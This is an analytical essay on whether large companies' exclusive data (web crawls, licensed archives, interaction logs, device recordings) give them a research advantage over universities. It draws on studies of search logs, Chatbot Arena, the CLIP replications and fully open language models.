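On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released a rare record of pretraining at a leading company. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, another way of expressing loss, and published OpenAI's results as a first step. The results cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 (2022), all tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that had been kept out of training.

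*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and METR's sevenfold figure is a ratio of two slopes on that chart, so neither shows how much of the fall in loss came from data. Pachocki describes pretraining as fitting a predictor to "a very large corpus of data", which means that pretraining needs data but not that more data caused the acceleration. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis.

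More data of the same kind is unlikely to explain the fall in loss. Under either set of constants in Hoffmann's formula, the data term at ten trillion tokens is below 0.1. A fall of 0.156 a year would reduce that term to zero in about seven months with the 2022 constants, and in less than three with the 2024 ones. The comparison is rough, because the formula describes general text and OpenAI measured code. A change in the mixture of data is a more plausible cause. Raschka expects some future gains to come from work such as deciding how much code to include. Since the test consists of code, a larger share of code in training would lower the loss even without an increase in total data.

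gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that does without new data. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and when it solved the problem it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, using compute that had become available in the meantime. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, and does not claim to know that it is true.

The sevenfold figure may be too high. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test text is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. That change, which came with GPT-4o in 2024, could have hidden some of the earlier progress and so made the later progress look faster, though it cannot have caused the bend in 2026.

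Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and whatever earns a reward is strengthened. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimated that, among models anyone can download, capabilities at a given loss still rise about half as fast as the capabilities of the best such models. A good part of recent progress therefore did not come from more pretraining text.

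### Better scores and new knowledge

These figures measure how well models perform, and a company can raise a model's score without doing any fundamental research. But some general findings do require scale. Sun and colleagues could show that image recognition was still improving at 300 million images only because Google had that many labelled images. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes methods that bring little benefit, or even do harm, in small training runs but help more and more as compute grows. A researcher limited to small experiments would discard these methods, but that researcher lacks compute at least as much as data. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose finding changed how the whole field trains language models, needed hundreds of training runs but had more text than they used.

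Many other findings require neither proprietary data nor large models. Chai and Xiong, one of whom is at ETH Zurich, worked out how the value of repeated text declines using a public dataset and models of at most 2 billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the best-known formula in the field without training any language models, using numbers they read off a chart.

The scaling laws are also of little use for valuing the data that technology firms are most likely to have to themselves. Researchers fitted them to translated sentences, labelled photographs and ordinary text, much of it public. Records of what users asked, clicked on or corrected also contain information about what people wanted and whether they got it. A thousand such corrections might do more to reduce a model's mistakes than a billion more words from the web, or they might mostly repeat what the firm already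 knows. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with a formula that measures data by the number of tokens.

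## Which data only companies hold, and how they get and keep them

Large technology companies train models on a lot of data they do not own. They copy public web pages, buy licences and pay specialists to write examples. If a university could pay for the same data or a close equivalent, its disadvantage is a lack of money, and data ownership does not explain the company's lead.

The table sorts the main kinds of data by this standard, from least to most exclusive. Interaction logs record what users asked, clicked, accepted or corrected.

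| Data | How companies get them | Cost to the company | What keeps universities out | Does the company own them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages | Computing, storage and filtering | Blocks on crawlers, copyright, cost | No |
| Expert-written tasks and graded answers | Paying specialists | Wages | Price | Yes, but others can order their own |
| Licensed archives | Contracts with publishers and platforms | Up to tens of millions of dollars a deal | Price and contract terms | No, it buys access |
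| Recordings from vehicles and devices | From products in use | Little beyond storage | Cost of a fleet, privacy law | It controls them |
| Interaction logs | From running a service | Little beyond storage | The company's refusal, privacy law | It controls them, within privacy law |

### Data that companies buy

Companies pay programmers, lawyers and doctors to write problems for a model, solve them and grade the model's attempts. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors, whom a well-funded university group could also have afforded to hire. Harder tasks require people who charge more. If 10,000 tasks each took an expert two hours at 100 dollars an hour, the set would cost 2 million dollars, a small sum for a large company but a very large one for most academic laboratories. The company can keep its tasks secret, but a university with 2 million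 dollars could commission its own set.

Archives are also for sale, sometimes for more than cash. In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) describes 60-million-dollar deals that the discussion site Reddit made with both Google and OpenAI for ongoing access to new posts. The deals also committed Reddit to Google's cloud service and made OpenAI an advertising partner. A university has no cloud service or advertising budget to offer. But because Reddit sold the posts to two competitors, neither has exclusive access to them.

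### Data that come with a business

According to Radsch, several platforms changed their terms of service so they could train AI systems on what users post, mostly without explicitly notifying them. Users who object usually have to opt out. Meta trained models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, Microsoft used content from LinkedIn and the code-hosting site GitHub, and X passed users' data to its sister company xAI.

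Users generally keep the copyright in what they post on such platforms, but the company has a licence to use the posts and, more importantly, controls the servers. Google trains on videos from YouTube, where people upload more than 500 hours of footage every minute, but it has told other companies that doing the same would violate YouTube's terms. A bigger research budget would not help a university much in a case like this, because the company is not selling the data.

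Companies hold recordings from vehicles and devices that universities lack, partly because companies can collect them more cheaply. A manufacturer that has sold a million cars with cameras can collect driving scenes with equipment its customers paid for, while a university would have to buy the cars and hire the drivers. In most countries anyone may film a public road, so the university could get similar video, but each hour would cost it far more. The manufacturer's advantage comes from its business and would remain even if it could not keep its recordings secret. Speech recorded in people's homes is harder to replace, because a researcher needs the speakers' consent as well as microphones.

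Start-ups often depend on data that belong to their customers. Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth*, surveyed AI start-ups and found that 56 percent trained on proprietary data they had collected themselves and 79 percent used data from customers. Start-ups with proprietary data later raised more venture capital, even after adjustment for age, location and earlier funding. The funding result comes from only about 150 firms, and start-ups able to collect unusual data may also be better run, which could explain some of the difference. Investors were judging future products, so their interest in proprietary data is weak evidence of its value for research.

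### The closing of the web

For years, most websites let crawlers copy their pages. A site's owner can ask particular crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but the crawlers' operators can ignore the request. Many more owners began making such requests after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited the websites behind C4, a widely used public collection of web text. It found that within a year, new restrictions covered about 5 percent of all the text and over 28 percent of the text from the most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of the collection.

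Website owners also use technical blocks, which work whether or not a crawler follows the site's instructions. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. X limited access to the programming interface that had let outside software download posts in bulk. Radsch sees a trend towards platforms banning outsiders from copying their content so that the platforms can keep it for themselves or sell it.

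Copyright is a separate barrier, and American courts have given developers mixed rulings. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), a federal judge in California ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. The judge also ruled that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that keeping millions of pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed that September to settle the case for 1.5 billion dollars, about 3,000 dollars for each of roughly half a million books.

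Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge in the same district decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, mainly because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. But the judge thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (February 2025), a court in Delaware had already rejected a fair-use defence from a start-up that used the summaries in a legal database to build a competing search tool. All three are trial-court decisions, which do not bind other courts.

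The *Bartz* settlement was expensive because of how Anthropic obtained the books. Buying half a million printed books at 20 dollars each would have cost 10 million dollars, plus scanning. University libraries already own millions of printed books, so if other courts follow the *Bartz* ruling, books may be one kind of training data that universities can obtain more easily than companies can.

European law also favours universities. A 2019 directive lets research organisations copy works for scientific data mining if they have lawful access to them, and a publisher cannot remove that right by contract. Companies may mine works too, but only where the owner has not reserved the right.

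Even so, universities probably lose more than companies when websites restrict access. A legal right to copy a page is of little use when the site blocks copying, and companies can afford licences that universities cannot. Companies that crawled the web before 2023 also still have their copies. If a licence forbids academic researchers from sharing the data, they cannot let others check their results.

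Many academic experiments, though, need little text. The figures on scaling suggest that researchers can compare training methods with a few billion tokens, and there is still plenty of open text for that. Companies training the largest models will run short sooner, but the same figures imply that each extra trillion tokens is worth less to them. Universities will therefore feel the loss most in research that needs recent material, such as studies of news or of how people now talk online. For most of this material, the obstacle is price or a site owner's refusal, and the companies that can get it buy access from its owners.

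### How users produce data and data attract users

Interaction logs could give a company a growing advantage if more users produce more data, more data improves the product, and a better product attracts more users, but none of these three steps is automatic.

1. Users leave records, but these are often hard to interpret. A user who stops typing may have found the answer or given up.
2. The company has to filter the records and retrain or adjust its models before the product improves.
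3. The better product attracts more users only if people notice the improvement and care enough to switch.

Suppose that 1 percent more users bring 1 percent more data, that this raises quality by *a* percent, and that each 1 percent of quality brings *b* percent more users. The first 1 percent gain in users then brings in another *ab* percent, and the loop repeats. If *ab* is less than 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − *ab*) percent. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 2, for example, it is 1.25 percent. If *ab* is 1 or more, the gain keeps growing until something else limits it. A company can therefore have very useful data and still have a weak loop if its users hardly respond to quality.

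The loop is stronger when a product learns both from each user and from all users together. A music service that knows one listener's taste can serve that person better than a rival with the same number of customers. Radsch notes that dominance is more likely when both kinds of learning occur.

A strong loop does not necessarily lead to more research. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) summarises a theoretical model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which user data make innovation cheaper. A small firm with a better idea knows that the dominant firm could copy it at lower cost, so the small firm does not invest. The dominant firm then faces little competition and can also invest less. This is close to Arrow's point about monopolists, and it complicates Hartmann and Henkel's argument, because exclusive data may weaken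 the pressure to do research even though they make it more productive.

### What search engines gain from their logs

Search is the best-studied case because each click gives some indication of whether a result was useful. In April 2020, Klein and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, which produced results for the same queries using between 0.1 and 100 percent of its records of past clicks. Cliqz kept its algorithm and its index of web pages the same throughout. Nearly 600 people, who did not know where the results came from, rated a selection of them on a seven-point scale.

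For the most popular 5 percent of queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 percent of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For the other 95 percent, its results were still improving when it used all its data, and Google's were clearly better. These rare queries, each searched about once a week, made up 74 percent of all searches.

The method may exaggerate the effect for rare queries. To imitate having less data, Klein and colleagues multiplied the number of clicks on each page by a fraction and rounded down. A page with a single click lost it even at 90 percent of the data, whereas deleting clicks at random would have removed only a tenth of such clicks. The researchers consider their estimates conservative for other reasons, including that they did not retrain the algorithm on the smaller data sets, which would probably have made it worse. They also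 cite an experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen in China, where a small search engine lost access to the market leader's search suggestions. Users then clicked on its own suggestions 4.6 percent less often.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated the value of Google's logs to a much larger competitor, Microsoft's Bing. Using Bing's internal records, they measured how results for new queries improved as Bing collected more clicks. The share of results that users clicked on rose with the logarithm of the number of past queries, the same pattern that Sun and colleagues found for images. The estimate implies that Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent if it had Google's data. Allcott and colleagues consider this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work because it depends on strong assumptions.

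Allcott and colleagues also tested whether users respond to the quality of search results, in a field experiment with 2,354 people. Some Google users accepted money to switch to Bing for two weeks, and for part of this group a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. People noticed that the results were worse, but the reversal lowered Bing's share of users by only 3.4 percentage points. This drop was not statistically significant, although the true effect could have been as large as 9 points. The researchers concluded that giving Google's data to Bing would hardly change either company's market share. Habit and unfamiliarity mattered more. A third of those who switched to Bing for the money kept it when they could choose freely.

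The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Bing already had far more data than Cliqz and so had less to gain from adding more. A university with no logs is in a worse position than Cliqz was, and a first small sample would probably be more useful to it than Google's entire archive would be to Bing. Logs can therefore be valuable for research even where the commercial feedback loop is weak, though a modest sample may be enough to compare two ranking methods.

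Economists who doubt that data give lasting power emphasise diminishing returns. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that a search company gains only modestly from having more data than its competitors. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) studied Amazon's product demand forecasts. A longer sales history improved a product's forecast, but each additional period helped less. Adding more products to a category mostly made no difference. The forecasts also improved over the years for reasons unrelated to the amount of data, which suggests that Amazon was getting better at modelling.

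Varian had an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the Cliqz and Bing results also show diminishing returns. The disagreement is mostly about how soon the returns become negligible. This happens early for popular queries, but even a large company may have few examples of rare ones, and the same could be true of unusual chatbot questions. Amazon's sales forecasts are poor evidence about such questions, because a sales history contains nothing like the reasoning or corrections in a long conversation.

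### Unequal access to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Each vote records a preference, so the site produces much the same kind of data as a commercial chatbot. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers.

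"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt, and that Google had received 19.2 percent. Together with Meta and Anthropic, these companies had 62.8 percent, 68 times as much as a group of leading academic and non-profit laboratories that included Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. The shares overlap somewhat because each prompt goes to two providers.

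Several of the site's practices contributed to the gap. The site let some companies test many unreleased versions of a model at once and collect prompts from each. Meta had 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. The site also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34 percent of comparisons, while the figure for the smaller company Reka never exceeded 3.3 percent. The site retired open models more often than closed ones. A provider that ran its own model for the site could record every prompt sent to it, while one whose model ran on someone else's computers could request only 20 percent of the prompts.

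To measure how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on three mixtures of examples. They used an AI judge to compare each version's answers with a Meta model's on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
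| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on the Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate but did not improve its general knowledge. Repeated prompts may be part of the reason. About 7 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. A company that holds earlier prompts can therefore prepare its model for later ones, which raises the model's ranking without adding to anyone's understanding of AI.

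Arena, the organisation behind the site, disputed much of this. It put the share of open models at 40.9 percent and accused the paper of reporting only 8.8 percent. But the 8.8 percent covers only fully open-source models. The paper reports another 29.7 percent for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the total of 38.6 percent is close to Arena's figure. Arena also replied that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that large laboratories submitted more because they built more. If so, academic laboratories had less data because they had fewer models to submit, largely because they had less money.

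Arena's objection to the training experiment is stronger. ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so a doubled win rate there does not imply a similar gain among human voters. Singh and colleagues answer that scores on ArenaHard closely track the public ranking. But that correlation comes from comparing different models and might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's prompts. Most of these researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this.

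Chatbot Arena also shows that a university group can attract users and start a feedback loop by collecting their preferences. It began in 2023 as a research project at Berkeley, but the loop was so valuable that the project left the university and became a business. Its paid evaluations were bringing in 100 million dollars in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October investors valued it at 3.1 billion dollars, as reported in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

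### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Companies rarely put a price on their logs. A partial exception is the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. On 2 December 2026 the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won an auction for its consumer platform with a bid of over 32 million dollars. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at 24.7 million. The buyer gets the brand, website, apps, AI models, and users' accounts and chat histories, but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

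The price covers the whole platform, so nobody can tell how much of it the buyer paid for the chats. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that state attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. If the chats were the only thing of value, $32 million would be about $1.70 per adult account. That is low for years of intimate conversation, but a bankrupt company facing lawsuits has little bargaining power, and the buyer may expect legal trouble of its own.

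Customer records can sell for much more. In 2025 the co-founder of the bankrupt genetic testing company 23andMe and a non-profit research institute agreed to pay 305 million dollars for the company's assets, mainly its customers' DNA data, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). A drug company had offered nearly 50 million dollars less. So a non-profit with enough money can acquire private records, at least when the company that owns them has gone bankrupt.

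Character.AI controls its users' chats, but its right to sell them is uncertain. The attorneys general of 42 states tried to block the sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argued that the company may have had no legal right to collect or use some of the data behind its models. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, pointed out that the sale also depends on a court order allowing the company to transfer the chats without further consent from users. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

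Character.AI defended the transfer by saying that the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, and that it was not selling user data to a data buyer. A university that wanted the chats for research and did not want to run a chatbot service could not have made that argument, even if it had offered more money.

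## How far open data can replace company data

Companies with large private data sets mostly use data that anyone can download in their published AI research. In *Data Engineering for Everyone*, Janapa Reddi, Diamos and colleagues (2021) checked 1,977 papers by Facebook, Google and Microsoft from 2015 to 2020 and found that 78.3 percent used open data sets. They searched each paper for "dataset" and similar terms, and counted it as using open data if they found a place online to download the data.

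| Company | Papers checked | Used open data | First year covered | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 737 | 77.5% | 68.2% (2015) | 81.6% |
| Google | 605 | 77.4% | 85.2% (2015) | 78.5% |
| Microsoft | 635 | 80.2% | 72.1% (2017) | 86.7% |

Janapa Reddi and colleagues concluded that the use of open data was growing. It grew at Microsoft and, with some ups and downs, at Facebook, but Google's share hardly changed after 2017.

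The count probably understates how much companies rely on private data. Researchers can train a model on private data and report its score on a public benchmark, as Sun and colleagues did with JFT-300M and COCO, but the method has only two categories for such a paper. The count also covers only what companies chose to publish, and for Google only papers from four conferences, which leaves out the distillation paper. On the other hand, the 21.7 percent may include theoretical papers that use no data, because the published method does not explain how the team treated them. Four of the five researchers belonged to MLCommons, a non-profit that builds open data sets, and their article calls for more such data sets.

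Even a perfect count would weight all papers equally, but a fifth of them could easily include most of the papers that put companies ahead. The question also matters to regulators. *Use of exclusive data for corporate research on machine learning* (2025), an article in *Technology in Society*, treats it as an issue for innovation and competition policy.

Private data are much more common in medical research, where hospitals hold most of the records. In *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers*, Heller, Rickman and colleagues (2019) examined 100 papers a year from a medical-imaging conference between 2014 and 2018. They found that 271 of the 500 papers (54.2 percent) used only private data, though the share fell from 64 percent in the first year to 44 percent in the last. Authors used their own data in 309 papers but released it publicly with only 15. Among papers with the same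 policy on code and open access, those that used public data received about 61 percent more citations a year than those that did not. Heller and colleagues could not adjust for the authors' reputations, which may explain part of the gap.

Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, searched about 2,600 health-AI papers from 2018 to 2024 for the names of well-known public data sets. By that measure, 65 to 75 percent of papers each year relied on private data. The true share is probably lower, because a hand check of 30 papers found that half used public data, while the search had detected only a third. Papers by companies alone mentioned public data more often than academic papers did. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because they counted research hospitals as academic. In this field, then, academic researchers are often the ones with exclusive data.

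### Testing distillation on public and private data

Distillation shows what private data can add to an idea, because Google's researchers tried it on both kinds. At Cornell, researchers had trained a small model on a large one's outputs for unlabelled examples. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, made those outputs more informative. A classifier gives each category *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and converts the scores into probabilities with this formula:

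*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T*, called the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a model classifies a photograph of a BMW and gives "car" a score of 10, "garbage truck" 4 and "carrot" 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.75, 0.25 and 0.005 percent. At a temperature of 5, they are 70, 21 and 9 percent. A small model trained on the second set of numbers learns that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, which it would not have learned from the label "car" alone.

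Hinton and colleagues first tried distillation on MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training examples. A large network made 67 test errors and a small one made 146, but the small network made only 74 when it also learned from the large one's outputs. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. The small network still recognised 98.6 percent of the test 3s after the researchers corrected its tendency to avoid that answer.

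The team then turned to private data, training ten copies of a model close to the one behind Android's voice search on about 2,000 hours of spoken English. Combining the ten raised accuracy at classifying short slices of sound from 58.9 to 61.1 percent, and a single distilled model reached 60.8 percent. The distilled model also reduced the share of words transcribed wrongly from 10.9 to 10.7 percent. The team used JFT, which then had 100 million images, mainly to study how to train groups of specialist networks.

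The public digits were therefore enough to show that the method worked. Google's recordings showed that it also worked in a large commercial system, which probably persuaded more people to use it. Yue is right that the company's data and computers made this demonstration possible, but outsiders could soon collect as much data. By 2021, according to Janapa Reddi and colleagues, MLCommons had collected and labelled 87,000 hours of speech for less than $20,000, whereas labelling it by hand would have cost an estimated $10 million. Part of the saving came from having software read generated text aloud, which gives a perfect transcript but sounds less like the way people speak to their phones.

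### Rebuilding OpenAI's image collection

MLCommons took ImageNet as its model for building data cheaply. Around 2005, researchers at Princeton tried to find pictures for the words in WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, and realised that doing it by hand would take too long. They wrote a crawler that found candidate images through web search, designed a way to label hundreds of images at once for a few cents, and used learning algorithms to pick the images most worth a person's time. They labelled about 10 million images for under 40,000 dollars, or less than half a cent each. Most experiments use a subset of about a million.

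OpenAI's CLIP was harder to replicate with open data. CLIP learns to match images with captions, so it can sort photographs into categories that a user describes in words. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), it classified 76.2 percent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs and never released them. But the pairs came from public websites, so only the selection was exclusive to OpenAI.

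Three groups then built public replacements. LAION, a non-profit, gathered 400 million pairs and later 2.3 billion from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) set up *DataComp*, a competition in which everyone uses the same training code and compute and changes only the data. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) reconstructed OpenAI's selection method and called the result MetaCLIP. The table compares networks of the same size and design, trained with the same compute.

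| Training data | Image-caption pairs | Filtered with OpenAI's CLIP? | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private set | 400 million | No | 75.5% |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | Yes | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | Yes | 73.1% |
| MetaCLIP | 400 million | No | 76.2% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | Yes | 79.2% |

How researchers chose their image-text pairs mattered more than how many they had. With 400 million pairs each, models trained on LAION scored 2.7 points lower than those trained on OpenAI's data, while models trained on MetaCLIP scored 0.7 points higher. LAION's larger set has nearly six times as many pairs, but this added only 0.3 points.

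LAION compares better with OpenAI's data on finding photographs from captions than on ImageNet accuracy. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues found that a model trained on LAION placed the right photograph among the first five results for a caption 71.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for OpenAI's model of the same size. For each tenfold increase in compute, the classification error fell by about 31 percent with OpenAI's data and 22 percent with LAION's, while the error in finding photographs fell by about 11 percent with OpenAI's and 17 percent with LAION's. The rates for OpenAI are rough because they rest on only three models. *Scaling Language-Image Pre-training via Masking* (2022) also reports large, systematic gaps between models trained on the two collections.

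LAION's data were not fully independent of OpenAI's. LAION's builders used OpenAI's CLIP to judge which captions matched their images. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out that the collection imitates OpenAI's but still needs OpenAI's model. Xu and colleagues call this a form of distillation, because the filtering passes on some of what CLIP learned from OpenAI's private image-caption pairs. DataComp-1B, the best performer in the table, depends on CLIP in the same way.

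MetaCLIP avoided this dependence by following the brief description OpenAI had published. Xu and colleagues first rebuilt a list of 500,000 search terms from WordNet and Wikipedia, estimating the cut-offs that OpenAI had left out. They then kept web images whose captions contained at least one of the terms, with a limit of about 20,000 image-caption pairs per term. The limit matters because a few terms dominate the web. The word "photo" appeared in 54 million captions, and about 3 percent of the terms accounted for 94.5 percent of all matches. In tests with a smaller network, unselected English pairs gave 57.4 percent accuracy. Matching captions to the list raised this to 60.8 percent, and adding the limit raised it to 65.5 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for OpenAI's own data.

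OpenAI's exclusive selection therefore gave it an advantage in image classification for a little over two years. Competing with it took a lot of compute. The largest run in DataComp needs about 40,000 hours on an A100, a high-end Nvidia chip, or $80,000 at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. Cherti and colleagues used up to 1,520 A100s, mainly on a public supercomputer in Germany, and most of the MetaCLIP team worked at Meta. But the smallest DataComp run takes only four hours on one chip, and methods of selecting data rank in much the same order at every scale. A small university group can therefore study how to choose training data, even if it cannot afford to train the final model.

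The replacements succeeded because the raw material was on the open web. Nobody outside a company could rebuild its collection of private photographs or search clicks, even with a published description of how the company chose them.

### Language models trained on open data

Many models that people call open do not use open data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. Some, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models, fall in between and come with much but not all of their data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, classed 27 of its 41 selected models as open-weight only and 14 as open-source or reproducible.

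Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the strongest open-weight models about four months behind the best closed models in September. But none of the 16 notable releases that Mozilla examined came with the training-data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The performance of these models therefore shows that one company can catch up with another, but it is little evidence of what anyone can do with open data.

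Fully open models still trail open-weight ones, as Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Apertus 1.5*. But their own 8-billion-parameter model followed instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight ones. It belongs to Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. The developers use only openly available data and leave out pages whose owners have asked crawlers to stay away, even if the request came after the page was copied.

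The clearest measure of the gap comes from Marin, a project that began at Stanford and now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena. Its Snowball model has 67 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) places Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size and roughly level with gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

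Researchers trained the same CLIP model on a company's data and on open data, but nobody has done this for a language model because the leading companies do not release their data. Researchers so far have to separate the effects of data and compute indirectly.

Instella-MoE is a fully open model from the chipmaker AMD that uses 2.8 billion parameters per token. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), it matches or beats both fully open and open-weight models of comparable active size. AMD chose the comparisons, but the result suggests that relying on open data does not put a small model at a great disadvantage when its developer has plenty of chips and engineers.

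Marin's largest model, which has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token, supports the same conclusion. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a plan to train it on 18 trillion tokens, including code, scientific text and records of models carrying out tasks, and to document the data publicly. The project could assemble this much text itself, but the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation donated the compute, according to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026). *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that the run used 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each and about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is between four and five times the compute used to train Chinchilla in 2022. Pretraining finished on 5 November, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026).

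More ordinary text would probably improve a model of this kind only slightly. Under the corrected scaling formula, unlimited extra text of the same quality would lower the loss by only about 0.03 from its level at 18 trillion tokens, though this extrapolates far beyond the experiments on which the formula is based.

The shortage of open data is more serious for post-training than for pretraining. Feuer writes that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public, and that open software for reinforcement learning is immature. Other young laboratories bought closed data sets from brokers and built their own software, so this part of the gap is mostly due to cost. These cases suggest that compute, post-training data and engineering limit fully open models more than a lack of pretraining text does.

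Much fundamental research does not require a frontier model. The title of *Puro-2B* (2026) advertises a small model from a "poor lab" trained for no more than 5,090 dollars. In November, the non-profit Ai2 released five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says they come with copies saved during training, so that researchers with modest compute can study how language models learn. Users can trace the larger model in Ai2's *Olmo 3* back to its training data. To tell whether a model worked out an answer or memorised it, a researcher needs to see what it was trained on, so an open model is more useful for such questions than a better closed one.

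### Synthetic data and learning from checked answers

Universities can also benefit from private data without seeing them, by using a model that a company trained. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing, and found that 87 used a pretrained model and that industry had produced nearly all such models. Of the 50 papers written only by academics, 43 used a pretrained model. More than half of the papers that introduced new data sets also came from companies, so some of the open data that universities use are available because a company chose to release them. Fully open models have since given researchers a weaker alternative to company models.

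Synthetic data are training examples that a model or simulator produces. A program can generate arithmetic problems with their answers, and a language model can turn a web page into questions and answers or generate a task for another model. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a 4-billion-parameter research assistant, released on 1 December 2026, that was trained entirely in simulated search environments. Software generated both the tasks and the environments, and researchers can own both. They replace a search company's records in training. But researchers who use a company's model to generate examples still depend on that company for the quality of the data, and a weaker open model may produce examples with more mistakes and less variety.

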